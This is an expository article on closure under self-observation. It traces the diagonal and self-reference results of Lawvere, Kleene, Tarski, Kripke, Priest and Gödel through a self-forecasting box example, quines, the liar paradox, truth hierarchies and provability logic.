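# Closure under self-observation: assuming that a system can observe its own observing

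## What it means for a system to observe its own observing

Closure under self-observation is the assumption, in a model of an observer, reasoner or agent, that the system can observe, have beliefs about or predict everything it does when it observes, believes or predicts. The phrase is not specific to one theorem or school. The assumption arises in logic when a language has a word for "true" that applies to its own sentences, in game theory when players know what they know, in physics when the observer is part of the system under observation, and in research on artificial agents when a program has to reason about a world that contains the program. In each of these fields someone has derived a contradiction from the assumption, often in a few lines, and much of the later work is about what to give up to avoid it.

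### A box that forecasts itself

"Observation" here means any act by which a system registers a fact, such as a measurement, a belief, a proof, a forecast, or a decision to count a sentence as true. Each has content that can be right or wrong.

A meta-observation is an observation whose object is one of the system's own observations. For example, suppose a box on a workbench has a light sensor, a printer and one memory cell. Once a minute, the box prints 1 if the bench is light and 0 if it is dark. Ten seconds before printing each digit, it stores a forecast of that digit in the memory cell. The printed digit is an observation of the bench, while the forecast is a meta-observation because its object is the box's own coming reading.

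The box needs some information about itself, as well as about the bench, to forecast well. For example, it needs to represent that its sensor reacts slowly at dusk. A system's self-model is the part of its representation of the world that represents the system itself. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) lists seven features that recur across many examples of observers, including an internal model, self-monitoring, and a boundary between self and environment. The box's boundary encloses both its sensor and its memory cell, so what the cell holds is a fact about the box.

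Now suppose the box can forecast only light readings. It can register that the next reading will be 1, but it cannot register anything about a digit that depends on its own forecasts, so it is not closed. Closure under self-observation is the assumption that every meta-observation belongs to the same class as the observations it is about. A closed box can read and forecast its own forecasts, and it can make forecasts about a printed digit that depends on the memory cell, just as it can about one that depends on the lamp.

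### Expressing, getting it right, leaving nothing out

People who assume closure often assume several things at once. The weakest version is that the system can express facts about its own observing. The box meets this condition as soon as its memory cell has room for a claim about the next digit, even if the claim is wrong. A stronger version adds correctness, meaning that whatever the system registers about its own observing is true. A box that forecasts 1 every minute can express claims about its observing, but it is wrong whenever the bench is dark. The strongest version adds completeness, meaning that the system registers every fact about its observing. A box under a skylight that fills its cell only at noon might be correct every day of the year, but it would still miss the other 1,439 minutes of each day.

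An observer's record of its own observing can also be correct but incomplete in less artificial cases. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2005) argues that no observer can observe whether its own observation was perfect. The paper allows that real observers may well make perfect observations, with high probability and for many properties, and that a second observer may check the first. So the first observer's records can lack a fact about its own success that another observer could learn.

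Self-description does not by itself produce a contradiction. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, call a living system self-referential if its representation of itself includes that representation. They see no problem when a whole refers to one of its parts, but a contradiction may follow when it refers to itself as a whole. Their example is Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that do not belong to themselves can neither belong to itself nor fail to. The contradiction depends on the "not", since the set of all sets that do belong to themselves may belong to itself consistently.

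The box has a version of this if we disconnect the light sensor from the printer and run a wire from the memory cell to the printer instead, so that the box prints whatever digit it has just forecast. Each forecast is then self-referential, because the digit it predicts depends only on the forecast, yet the box is right every minute. The one oddity is that nothing outside the box determines whether the digit is 0 or 1.

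### Why the infinite regress is not the obstacle

An older worry about self-models is that they require endless nesting. If the self-model represents the whole box and is itself in the box, it has to contain a model of itself, which has to contain another, and so on, and no finite memory can hold them all. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (Realpe-Gómez, 2018) describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's answer for the case of the brain. He argues that the brain cannot discover that its model of the world is a model, so it takes the model for reality and the nesting stops. The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen held that self-modelling is fundamental to life, but he ran into regresses and paradoxes when he tried to express it in conventional mathematics. Abramsky and colleagues report that he concluded that life is not an algorithm.

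The course notes *The Recursion Theorem* present the worry as an argument about machines making machines. A machine that produces another machine must, it seems, be more complicated than its product. That would mean no machine can produce itself, since no machine is more complicated than itself, but living things, if they are machines, do so all the time.

The premise about complexity is false, and a line of code in the programming language Python is enough to refute it. The naive approach does fail. The program `print('hello')` prints the word hello and not the program. Wrap the whole thing in another print command and the result prints the first program but not itself, and every further wrapper leaves one wrapper unprinted. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) likens the outermost print command to the homunculus, the little man in the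 head who watches the brain's inner screen and who would need a little man of his own. This program, however, prints exactly itself:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a piece of text under the name `s`. The second half prints that text, inserting a copy of it in quotation marks at `%r` and turning the doubled percent sign into a single one. The stored text is a template of the whole program with a gap where the template itself belongs, so filling the gap reproduces the program character for character. Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The program contains one incomplete description of itself and a rule for completing that description from itself, so it doesn't need an infinite stack of copies.

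Stephen Kleene stated and proved the general fact in 1938, in two lines of a short note (Moschovakis 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*). Let f be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and an ordinary input x. Then there is a program z which, on every x, does exactly what f does when given z and x. So a programmer can write "let z be my own text" and then do anything computable with z, such as measuring its length, searching it for errors, or running it.

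The proof uses a mechanical procedure S that takes a program p and a text q and returns the program S(p, q), which is p with q filled in as its first input. Let e be the program that, on inputs t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x), and let z = S(e, e). Running z on x is then the same as running e on inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

The box can therefore hold a complete plan of its own construction and consult it, but the plan does not give a quick answer about what the box will do. If the forecasting program works by running its own text, each run starts another, and no forecast ever arrives. This regress is in running time. The description stays finite, and a program may also reason about its text without running it. Sung (2026) argues in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* that a machine limited to T steps cannot certify its own halting at step T, because reaching the verdict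 takes at least one more step. The argument is informal and assumes that step-by-step simulation is the only way to find out whether the machine halts.

### Lawvere's theorem

The mathematician F. William Lawvere gave the real obstacle a general form in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted in 2006). It is a single theorem behind well-known arguments of Cantor about infinite sets, Russell about set membership, Gödel about proof and Tarski about truth. Lawvere worked in category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) restates the theorem for ordinary sets and functions, which is all the box needs.

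Take two sets, A and B, and suppose that each member of A is the name of some function from A to B. Write f(a, x) for the value that the function with the name a gives at x. A fixed point of a map is a value that the map leaves unchanged. The theorem is that if every function from A to B has a name in A, then every map from B to B has a fixed point. Four lines prove it:

1. Let α be any map from B to B, and define a function g from A to B by g(x) = α(f(x, x)).
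2. By assumption g has a name in A. Call the name t, so that g(x) = f(t, x) for every x.
3. Now put t in the place of x: f(t, t) = g(t) = α(f(t, t)).
4. So α leaves the value f(t, t) unchanged, and f(t, t) is the fixed point.

The third line does the work, because there a function receives its own name as input.

People mostly use the theorem's contrapositive. Let B contain only 0 and 1, and let α swap them. The swap has no fixed point, so no set A can hold names for all the functions from A to B. For example, suppose the box stores three tests, P, Q and R, each taking the text of a test and returning 0 or 1. Each row below gives the results of one test on the texts of all three.

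| | text of P | text of Q | text of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the result of each test on its own text: 0, 1, 1. Swapping every digit gives 1, 0, 0. This new row differs from P's row in the first column, from Q's in the second and from R's in the third, so it is not in the table.

A missing row is unsurprising with three tests, since there are eight possible rows of three digits and the table holds only three. But the recipe works for a table of any size, including an infinite one, where comparing the number of possible rows with the number of spaces is less simple. Adding the missing row as a fourth test, N, does not help. The table then needs a fourth column for the text of N, and if N returns the opposite of what each test returns on its own text, its result in that column must be the opposite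 of itself.

Yanofsky notes that any set with two or more members has a map without a fixed point, so for plain sets the theorem's assumption fails in every case of interest. Its positive half has content only where extra structure limits which functions count, as when A holds programs and only computable functions are allowed. He also observes that the proof needs a name only for g, the reversed diagonal, and not for every function. A system can therefore fall far short of describing everything about itself and still run into the contradiction.

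Even the diagonal is unnecessary. If we choose one entry from each column, with at least one from every row, changing every chosen entry again produces a row that is not in the table. Yanofsky therefore asks whether self-reference really plays a role in these theorems, but leaves the question open.

His survey applies the scheme to more than a dozen cases, including the liar sentence ("this sentence is false"), Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt. It also covers positive results such as Kleene's recursion theorem and self-reproducing machines. The harmless quine and the harmful paradox follow from the same few lines of algebra and differ only in the set B of possible values. The theory of computation counts running forever without returning anything as a possible behaviour of a program. By Kleene's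 theorem, there is a program that fetches its own text, runs it, and returns the opposite digit. This is consistent because the program never returns a digit. Reversal therefore has a fixed point when "no answer" is a value, but not when the only values are 0 and 1 and an answer is due every minute.

Yanofsky concludes that these cases are limitations rather than paradoxes, and that contradictions appear when someone assumes a limitation does not exist. That seems right for most of his cases, though he concedes that a few do not fit this account. One is Richard's paradox, in which an English phrase appears to define a number that no English phrase defines.

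### The device that does the opposite of its own prediction

If we put an inverter into the wire between the box's memory cell and its printer, the box prints 1 when the cell holds 0 and 0 when the cell holds 1. The printed digit is still a reading of the cell, only in reversed notation, so a closed box must be able to forecast it like any other reading. But a correct forecast b would have to satisfy b = 1 − b, and neither digit does. The inverter plays the role of the map α in Lawvere's theorem.

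The box with the inverter fails to forecast itself even if it holds a full plan of itself, inverter included, and runs with perfect regularity. A bystander who can see into the memory cell will still know the next digit every time. A 2005 preprint, *Foundations of Nonlinear Dynamics or Real Dynamics, Ideal Dynamics, Unpredictable Dynamics*, describes the same arrangement, in which a computer predicts the colour of a ball and an attached device rolls out a ball of the other colour. It concludes that exact self-observation is impossible. That is too strong, since the box with the plain wire forecasts itself without error. The inverter shows only that some systems cannot forecast themselves correctly by any method.

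*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves a more general result, that no physical computer is predictable to itself, but the proof needs a more demanding definition of predictability. The computer must correctly answer a whole range of questions about its own output, including one whose right answer is the negation of whatever the computer answers. Even the box with the plain wire fails under this definition, because someone can ask it for the opposite of the digit it is about to give.

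The same construction defeats a predictor that was not built to forecast itself. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) shows how to construct such an experiment for any deterministic predictor with a fixed time limit. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment, then uses the answer to set a control so that the first recorded digit is the opposite of the forecast. Kleene's theorem guarantees that the experiment can have access to its own description, and the time limit guarantees that the predictor answers rather than running forever. The laboratory has to allow the predictor to run inside the experiment and its answer to be fed forward before the final readout.

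That second condition matters most. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael discusses a device that acts against any *revealed* prediction of its behaviour, and asks what would happen if a being that knew the position and momentum of every particle had to reveal its prediction to the device. The difficulty disappears if the being is allowed to keep its prediction secret. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) illustrates this with a sealed envelope. A predictor can write down what someone will do, let the person open the envelope afterwards, and be right every time. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers draw a related distinction between prediction by an observer outside the universe, which determinism makes possible in principle, and prediction by a subsystem within it.

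A closed system has no envelope to put its forecasts in. They are facts about the system, so they are among the things it can register and act on. One could cut the wire from the memory cell, but then the printer could no longer register forecasts, and that is to give up closure at exactly this spot. With the inverter in place, the box can express a forecast of its next digit, but its forecasts cannot be both correct and complete. Anyone who wants a consistent model of such a system has to give something up, and the known ways out are these:

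- restrict the language, so that the system cannot form the troublesome observation;
- leave gaps, so that some observations get no value;
- give up self-endorsement, so that the system does not vouch for its own outputs in general;
- accept error, so that some of what the system registers about itself is false;
- randomise, so that the system answers by chance where no definite answer is stable.

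## A language that contains its own truth predicate

The oldest exact form of closure under self-observation is the semantically closed language, defined by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, Tarski (1944) calls a language semantically closed if it has names for its own sentences, has a word "true" that applies to them, and lets its speakers assert every sentence that fixes the proper use of that word. Observing here means counting a sentence as true. Someone who asserts "'Snow is white' is true" registers a fact about a sentence. In a closed language, that assertion is also a sentence of the language, so the speaker can call it true as well.

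One schema fixes the proper use of "true":

'P' is true if and only if P.

In the schema "'P' is true if and only if P", any sentence of the language can replace P. The quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, and the sentence itself appears on the right. Tarski accepts a definition of truth as adequate only if every instance of the schema follows from it.

The schema combines correctness and completeness, which the box with the inverter could not have together. Read from left to right, it guarantees that if a sentence counts as true, things are as the sentence states. Read from right to left, it guarantees that every true sentence counts as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), which Jc Beall, Michael Glanzberg, Ellie Ripley and Lorenzo Rossi revised in July 2026, calls the first half release and the second capture.

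### The liar, line by line

Let L be a name for the sentence "L is not true". Eight lines lead from there to absurdity.

| Line | Statement | What permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L is the sentence "L is not true". | Closure: the language can name its own sentences and apply "true" to them |
| 2 | "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true. | The schema; also closure, since speakers assert this instance in the language itself |
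| 3 | L is true if and only if L is not true. | Lines 1 and 2; classical logic: two names of one thing are interchangeable |
| 4 | L is true or L is not true. | Classical logic: excluded middle |
| 5 | If L is true, then L is both true and not true. | Line 3 and classical logic |
| 6 | If L is not true, then L is both true and not true. | Line 3 and classical logic |
| 7 | L is both true and not true. | Lines 4 to 6; classical logic: reasoning by cases |
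| 8 | Snow is green, or anything else you like. | Line 7; classical logic: explosion, the rule that everything follows from a contradiction |

Tarski stops at line 3, which is already a contradiction in classical logic. His example sentence refers to itself by the journal page and line where it is printed, so a reader can confirm line 1 of the argument by looking at the page. He adds that the argument doesn't need an empirical fact of this kind.

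Dropping excluded middle is not enough to stop the argument. Suppose L is true. Then, by line 3, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition. So L is not true. But that is what L states, so L is true. This version of the argument uses reductio, the rule that lets us deny any supposition that leads to a contradiction, and does not use line 4.

Forbidding sentences that name themselves doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example of a postcard with "the sentence on the back is true" on the front and "the sentence on the front is false" on the back. In 1985 Stephen Yablo found a version with no loop, in which each person in an endless queue asserts that nobody further back is speaking truly. If anyone in the queue is right, then the next person back is wrong, so somebody even further back is right, which contradicts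 what the person we started with said. So nobody is right. But then the person at the front is right, since nobody behind is speaking truly.

Tarski concludes that a semantically closed language with ordinary logic is inconsistent. He thinks it superfluous to spell out the consequences of changing the logic, so he gives up closure. Everyday language looks closed but has no exact rules about what counts as a sentence or when one may assert it, so he only guesses that an exact language as close as possible to everyday speech would be inconsistent.

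### Truth in arithmetic

If we don't assume that a formal language is closed, the same reasoning gives a theorem instead of a paradox. The language of arithmetic can express statements about whole numbers using addition, multiplication and logical words such as "not" and "every". It has no quotation marks and no word for "true", but Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence a code number, so that a formula about numbers can also serve as a formula about sentences. For example, one formula holds for exactly the code numbers of sentences that begin with "not".

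By Tarski's undefinability theorem, no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). Then "not True(x)" would also be a formula. Gödel's method works like the self-printing program. For any formula Q(x), it produces a sentence G, with code number g, such that G holds if and only if Q(g) does. If Q(x) is "not True(x)", then G holds if and only if True(g) does not. But by the supposition, True(g) holds if and only if G does. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formula. Lawvere's theorem generalises this argument, among others.

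The philosopher Saul Kripke stresses how little the theorem rules out. His *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) argues that Gödel's work made self-referential sentences as legitimate as arithmetic itself. Arithmetic can also define truth for restricted classes of its own sentences, but no single formula can define it for all of them. Provability, unlike truth, is definable in arithmetic, so the two cannot be the same. Tarski notes that in a wide class of mathematical theories, some true sentences have no proof.

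### A ladder of languages

Tarski gives up closure and uses two languages. The object language, the one under discussion, has no truth predicate for its own sentences. Truth for it is defined in a metalanguage, which contains every sentence of the object language (or a translation of it), names for those sentences, and stronger logical resources. Tarski calls this last condition "essential richness" and shows that it is necessary and sufficient for a satisfactory definition. Without it, one could usually translate the metalanguage back into the object language and reconstruct the liar paradox there.

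Discussing truth in the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage, which requires another in turn. The result is a hierarchy of languages with predicates true₁, true₂, true₃ and so on, each applying only to sentences from lower levels. This blocks the liar paradox, because a sentence that applies "not true₁" to itself contains "true₁" and is therefore above the lowest level, the only one "true₁" covers. Applied to observation, the hierarchy places every meta-observation in a higher class than the observations it is about.

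Tarski thought that science loses nothing essential by this, and for formal work he was largely right. The ladder is less satisfactory as an account of the ordinary word "true", because English has one such word and the ladder has infinitely many. Even "it is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" uses two of them. No rung has a predicate for "true on some rung", because such a predicate would let one build the liar again, and defenders of the ladder need to explain why a phrase that seems so easy to understand is impossible. Kripke adds a technical objection. To say that every sentence in the series "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true" and so on is true, one needs a rung above all the finite ones, and when he wrote, nobody had worked out how to define such rungs in general.

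### Nixon and Dean

Kripke's main objection is that speakers have no way of knowing which level of "true" or "false" to use. His example comes from the Watergate scandal, in which John Dean, Richard Nixon's former White House counsel, testified against the president. Suppose Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false. His "false" must have a higher level than every "true" and "false" that Nixon has used on the subject, but Dean does not know what those levels are. Nixon may have remarked that his aide Haldeman told the truth when Haldeman said that Dean lied, and the level of that remark depends on what Dean said. If Dean chooses too low a level, his assertion does not cover everything Nixon said about Watergate.

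Suppose Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each man means to include the other's remark. The ladder of languages doesn't allow this, because each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet it is often easy to work out who is right. If Dean has made one other statement about Watergate that is plainly true, then Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, then Dean's remark is true.

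Ordinary talk about truth can also become paradoxical by bad luck. Suppose Jones's only assertion about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Suppose also that Nixon's assertions about Watergate are half true and half false, except for one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Then Jones's assertion is true if and only if it is false. His wording is not at fault, and he may not know there is a problem. Kripke concludes that we can't filter out paradoxical sentences in advance by inspecting their grammar or meaning, and that a theory of truth has to allow sentences that could turn out paradoxical depending on the facts. I think this is the strongest objection to the ladder as an account of ordinary speech, because it doesn't depend on a contrived sentence.

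### Kripke's construction on four sentences

Kripke's alternative keeps a single truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it, and gives up the assumption that every sentence has a truth value. At any point in his construction, "true" applies to some sentences, does not apply to others, and may be undefined for the rest. He borrows his rules for the logical words from Stephen Kleene. "Not P" is true if P is false, false if P is true, and undefined if P is undefined. "P or Q" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined. For Kripke, "undefined" marks a sentence that is meaningful but fails, as things stand, to make a statement, and he insists that it is not a third truth value.

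The idea is to teach the word "true" to someone who has never heard it, with one instruction: call a sentence true exactly when you are ready to assert it, and deny that it is true exactly when you are ready to deny it. Take a language with only four sentences:

- S: Snow is white.
- B: S is true.
- L: L is not true.
- H: H is true.

L is the liar, and logicians call H the truth-teller. At each stage the learner evaluates all four sentences using the current lists. The sentences that come out true form the list of truths for the next stage, and those that come out false form the list of falsehoods, which stays empty in this example.

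| Stage | "True" applies to | S | B | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | true | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | S | true | true | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | S, B | true | true | undefined | undefined |

At stage 0 the learner can evaluate S by looking at snow, but cannot evaluate the other three sentences because they contain the unknown word. At stage 1 "true" applies to S, so B comes out true. At stage 2 "true" applies to S and B, which are exactly the sentences that come out true at that stage. Another round changes nothing, so the construction has reached a fixed point. The language at that point contains its own truth predicate. This is the least fixed point, because every other fixed point agrees with all the values it assigns.

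The liar, L, never gets a value on this route. To evaluate L, the learner has to find it on one of the two lists, but L can be on a list only if it had a value at an earlier stage, so no stage can be the first at which it gets one. The same is true of the truth-teller, H, but the two sentences differ when we start from other lists. If H begins on the list of truths, it comes out true at every later stage, and if it begins on the other list, it always comes out false. Both choices lead to fixed points. L comes out false if it begins on the list of truths and true if it begins on the other list, so neither choice is stable. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value at the least fixed point, and paradoxical if it has a value at no fixed point. H is neither grounded nor paradoxical, and behaves like the box that prints its own forecast. L behaves like the box with the inverter, except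 that L can stay without a value, since Kleene's "not" leaves "undefined" as it is.

Richer languages need more stages, including some that come after all the finite ones, where the learner combines the lists from all earlier stages. The construction works because a sentence keeps its value once it has one. It must eventually stop because the sentences of a language form a set, so the learner runs out of new sentences to decide.

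The levels of Nixon's and Dean's statements now depend on what the two men happened to say, and neither has to choose one. Suppose that Dean's one plainly true statement does not contain the word "true", and that Nixon's other statements are all false and do not contain it either. Dean's plain statement gets its value at stage 0, Nixon's sweeping remark comes out false at stage 1, and Dean's sweeping remark comes out true at stage 2.

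Some laws of ordinary logic no longer hold, however. Under Kleene's rules, even "if L, then L" is undefined, and so is the instance of Tarski's schema for L. At a fixed point, a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status, but speakers cannot state this for every sentence by asserting the schema. Hartry Field's 2008 theory adds a stronger "if" to repair this, but requires much more complicated machinery.

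### Revenge

In the table above, "true" does not apply to L at stage 2 or any other stage. So L seems not to be true. But L is the sentence "L is not true", and if we may assert it, the liar paradox returns.

Logicians call this pattern revenge. It already troubled simpler proposals that declared "this sentence is false" neither true nor false. The reply was "this sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it states. Kripke's construction stays consistent because "L is not true" has no truth value at the fixed point, so nobody can correctly assert it in that language. We can assert it only in the language we use to describe the construction. Kripke himself concedes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

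Even the claim that the liar is neither true nor false cannot be asserted. Under Kleene's rules, and with "P" and "'P' is true" interchangeable, it is equivalent to the claim that the liar is both true and false. A careful defender of truth-value gaps therefore has to reject both claims without asserting the negation of either.

Kripke defends the least fixed point as a model of a language before its speakers start to theorise about truth. On his view, philosophers' terms such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" can belong to a later stage of the language. Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames hold, in effect, that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which a truth predicate need not express. Both replies are reasonable if the aim is to model how people use "true", but they leave the language without a complete account of its own sentences.

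Another response is to close the gap by counting every sentence without a value as not true. Classical logic then returns and "L is not true" becomes a true sentence of the language, but the language's own predicate "true" does not apply to it. Solomon Feferman's axioms for Kripke's construction, known as KF, can be consistently extended with release or capture, but not both. With release, the theory proves the liar and also proves that the liar is not true, so some of what it proves lies outside its own notion of truth. With capture, it proves that the liar is true and also refutes the liar. These two options correspond to incompleteness and error, the same alternatives as in the example of the box with the inverter.

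Field instead adds an operator, "determinately", so that he can describe the liar sentence as not determinately true. To describe "this sentence is not determinately true", he then needs "determinately determinately", and so on through infinitely many ever stronger operators. His theory is consistent, but the sequence of operators looks much like another hierarchy.

Tyler Burge, Charles Parsons and Michael Glanzberg treat revenge as central to the paradox. On their view, someone who reasons "L has no proper status, so L is not true, so L is true after all" makes no mistake, but the context changes partway through. In Burge's version, "true" has a hidden index, which context sets at whatever level makes sense of what people are saying. L is not true at the original index but is true at a higher one. This also answers much of the complaint about Nixon and Dean, since speakers no longer have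 to choose levels themselves. The account is weakest on evidence, since the fact that a hidden index would avoid the paradox is no sign that the English word "true" has one.

### Priest's inclosure schema

The philosopher Graham Priest thinks that all these attempts to avoid the contradiction are a mistake. His argument starts from a pattern that he finds in nearly every paradox of self-reference, the inclosure schema. It needs a collection Ω, a property that some collections have, and a function δ that turns a collection into an item. The schema has these conditions:

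- Existence: Ω exists and has the property.
- Transcendence: for every part x of Ω that has the property, δ(x) is not in x.
- Closure: for every such x, δ(x) is in Ω.

Since Ω counts as a part of itself, we can substitute Ω for x. Then δ(Ω) is not in Ω, by Transcendence, and is in Ω, by Closure.

For the liar, Ω is the collection of all true sentences, the property is being definable, and δ(x) is the sentence "this sentence is not in x". Let x be any definable collection of truths. If δ(x) were in x, it would be true, so it would not be in x. Hence δ(x) is not in x, which gives Transcendence. Since this is what δ(x) states, δ(x) is true, which gives Closure. When x contains only "snow is white", δ(x) is simply another truth outside x. A contradiction arises only when x is the collection of all truths. *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points* (2013) connects the schema with Yanofsky's version of Lawvere's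 theorem by proving that an inclosure can exist only if negation has a fixed point.

The standard theories deny different conditions. Tarski denies that the truths of a language are definable in that language, so Existence fails. In Kripke's least fixed point, the sentence δ(Ω) has no truth value and so is not among the truths, and Closure fails. Most set theorists respond to Russell's paradox by denying that the collection Ω exists as a set. Priest objects that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference* (Priest 2010) extends this demand to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

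Priest's uniform solution is dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. He accepts the derivation of the liar down to line 7 and rejects only line 8. His logic, LP (for "logic of paradox"), keeps excluded middle but drops explosion, so a contradiction about L does not entail arbitrary claims about snow. A construction like Kripke's works for this logic, with two lists that may overlap but must together cover every sentence. The liar is then on both. Unlike a defender of gaps, Priest can say in the language itself that the liar is both true and not true, which preserves closure in full but gives up consistency.

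The main reply is that an argument can fit the schema without being a paradox. Valor Abad (2008) makes this point in *The inclosure scheme and the solution to the paradoxes of self-reference* and concludes that the schema cannot explain what is wrong in the paradoxical cases or show by itself which theory solves them best. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013) gives the example of Cantor's diagonal proof, which supposes that a list contains every real number and then constructs one that is not on it. The natural conclusion is that no such list exists, not that the number is both on the list and off it. Priest can answer that an argument counts as an inclosure only if its premises are true, which excludes Cantor's list. But he and Tarski disagree about whether the premises about truth are true, so the schema can't settle the matter for him.

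The schema also does not cover Curry's paradox, a close relative of the liar. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then snow is green". Suppose C is true. Then the conditional holds and its antecedent is true, so snow is green. This shows that if C is true, then snow is green. That conditional is C itself, so C is true, and therefore snow is green. The argument uses neither negation nor explosion, so dropping explosion does not block it. Priest regards Curry's paradox as a different kind of case, and dialetheists have to block it separately, for instance by weakening the rules for "if".

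*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) applies the schema to systems that can rewrite the operations they use to tell their own parts apart. After a rewrite, the new self-description is still one of the system's possible self-descriptions (Closure), but it differs from the old one carried forward (Transcendence). This mismatch between two descriptions is a weaker result than the contradiction in Priest's schema.

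Dialetheism may face a revenge problem too. Suppose Priest wants to say that "snow is white" is true and not also false, unlike the liar sentence. He can assert that "snow is white" is not false, but in his logic a sentence can be both false and not false, so the assertion does not rule out that it is also false. Critics such as Stewart Shapiro conclude that dialetheists cannot express that a sentence is just true. Philosophers still dispute whether they need to.

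## A theory that reasons about its own proofs

Arithmetic can define which of its own sentences have proofs, though not which are true. Logicians usually show this for Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. Here an observation is a proof of a sentence, and a meta-observation is a proof that some sentence has a proof.

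### Sentences as numbers

PA can prove things about proofs only if proofs, like sentences, have code numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes the usual method, which begins by giving every symbol a number. The only essential requirement is that the coding be purely mechanical.

For example, let the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for "0", "S" (the next number after), "=" and "not". The false sentence 0 = 1, which PA writes as 0 = S0, then has the code 1321, and its negation has the code 41321. We negate a sentence by putting a 4 in front of its code, so we can express this grammatical relation in arithmetic. The number y codes the negation of the sentence with code x exactly when y = 4 × 10ᵏ + x, where k is the number of digits in x. Here 41321 = 4 × 10,000 + 1321.

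The full language has too many symbols for single-digit codes, so each symbol gets a two-digit code, and one more code marks the end of a line. A proof is then one long number. To test whether a number codes a proof, we check whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. This is a routine calculation, so there is a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a proof of the sentence with code x. We use this formula to define the provability operator □, where □P is the sentence "some number codes a proof of P".

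### The derivability conditions

The reasoning below relies mainly on three facts about □. Martin Löb formulated them in 1955 by simplifying conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. The arrow means "if ... then".

- **D1.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- **D2.** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** PA proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because PA can reproduce any finite calculation. If P has a proof, that proof has a code number, and a calculation confirms that the number codes a proof of P. So PA proves that this number does, and therefore that some number does. D2 holds because we can join two proofs. A proof of P → Q, followed by a proof of P and then Q as the last line, is a proof of Q.

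D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of PA. PA proves that whenever P has a proof, the calculation that checks that proof is also available as a proof. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) treats D3 as a special case of the principle that if a mechanical search succeeds, PA proves that it succeeds. Proving this principle inside the theory takes some induction. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, points out that D3 can fail for Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction.

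D3 states closure under self-observation exactly. If PA proves P, it also proves □P and □□P, so we don't need a hierarchy of theories in which each is used to describe the proofs of the one below. Tarski derived a contradiction from a language that was closed in a similar way. None follows here, because his schema for truth also lets us infer P from "'P' is true", while none of the three conditions lets us infer P from □P.

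### Gödel's sentence

Kurt Gödel found a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ not □G,

where the double arrow means "if and only if". The construction uses an operation on codes. Take the formula with code n and replace its variable x by the numeral for n. Call the code of the resulting sentence sub(n). The operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof of the sentence with code sub(x)", and let k be the code of B(x). The sentence G is B(k), that is, "no number codes a proof of the sentence with code sub(k)". But sub(k) is the code of what we get by putting k into B(x), which is G. Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, proves the general version, which Tarski's undefinability theorem also uses.

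The first incompleteness theorem follows. Suppose PA proves G. By D1, PA also proves □G. But PA proves that G implies "not □G", so it also proves "not □G" and is inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. In that case G is true, since it states only that G has no proof.

Showing that PA also does not prove "not G" requires a slightly stronger assumption. If PA proved "not G", it would prove □G, which states that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and PA proves this for each particular number by calculation. So PA would prove that some number has a certain property while refuting it for each particular number. Gödel assumed that PA never does this, an assumption he called ω-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser used a different sentence and needed to assume only consistency. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) informally describes Rosser's sentence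 as stating that any proof of it comes with a shorter proof of its negation.

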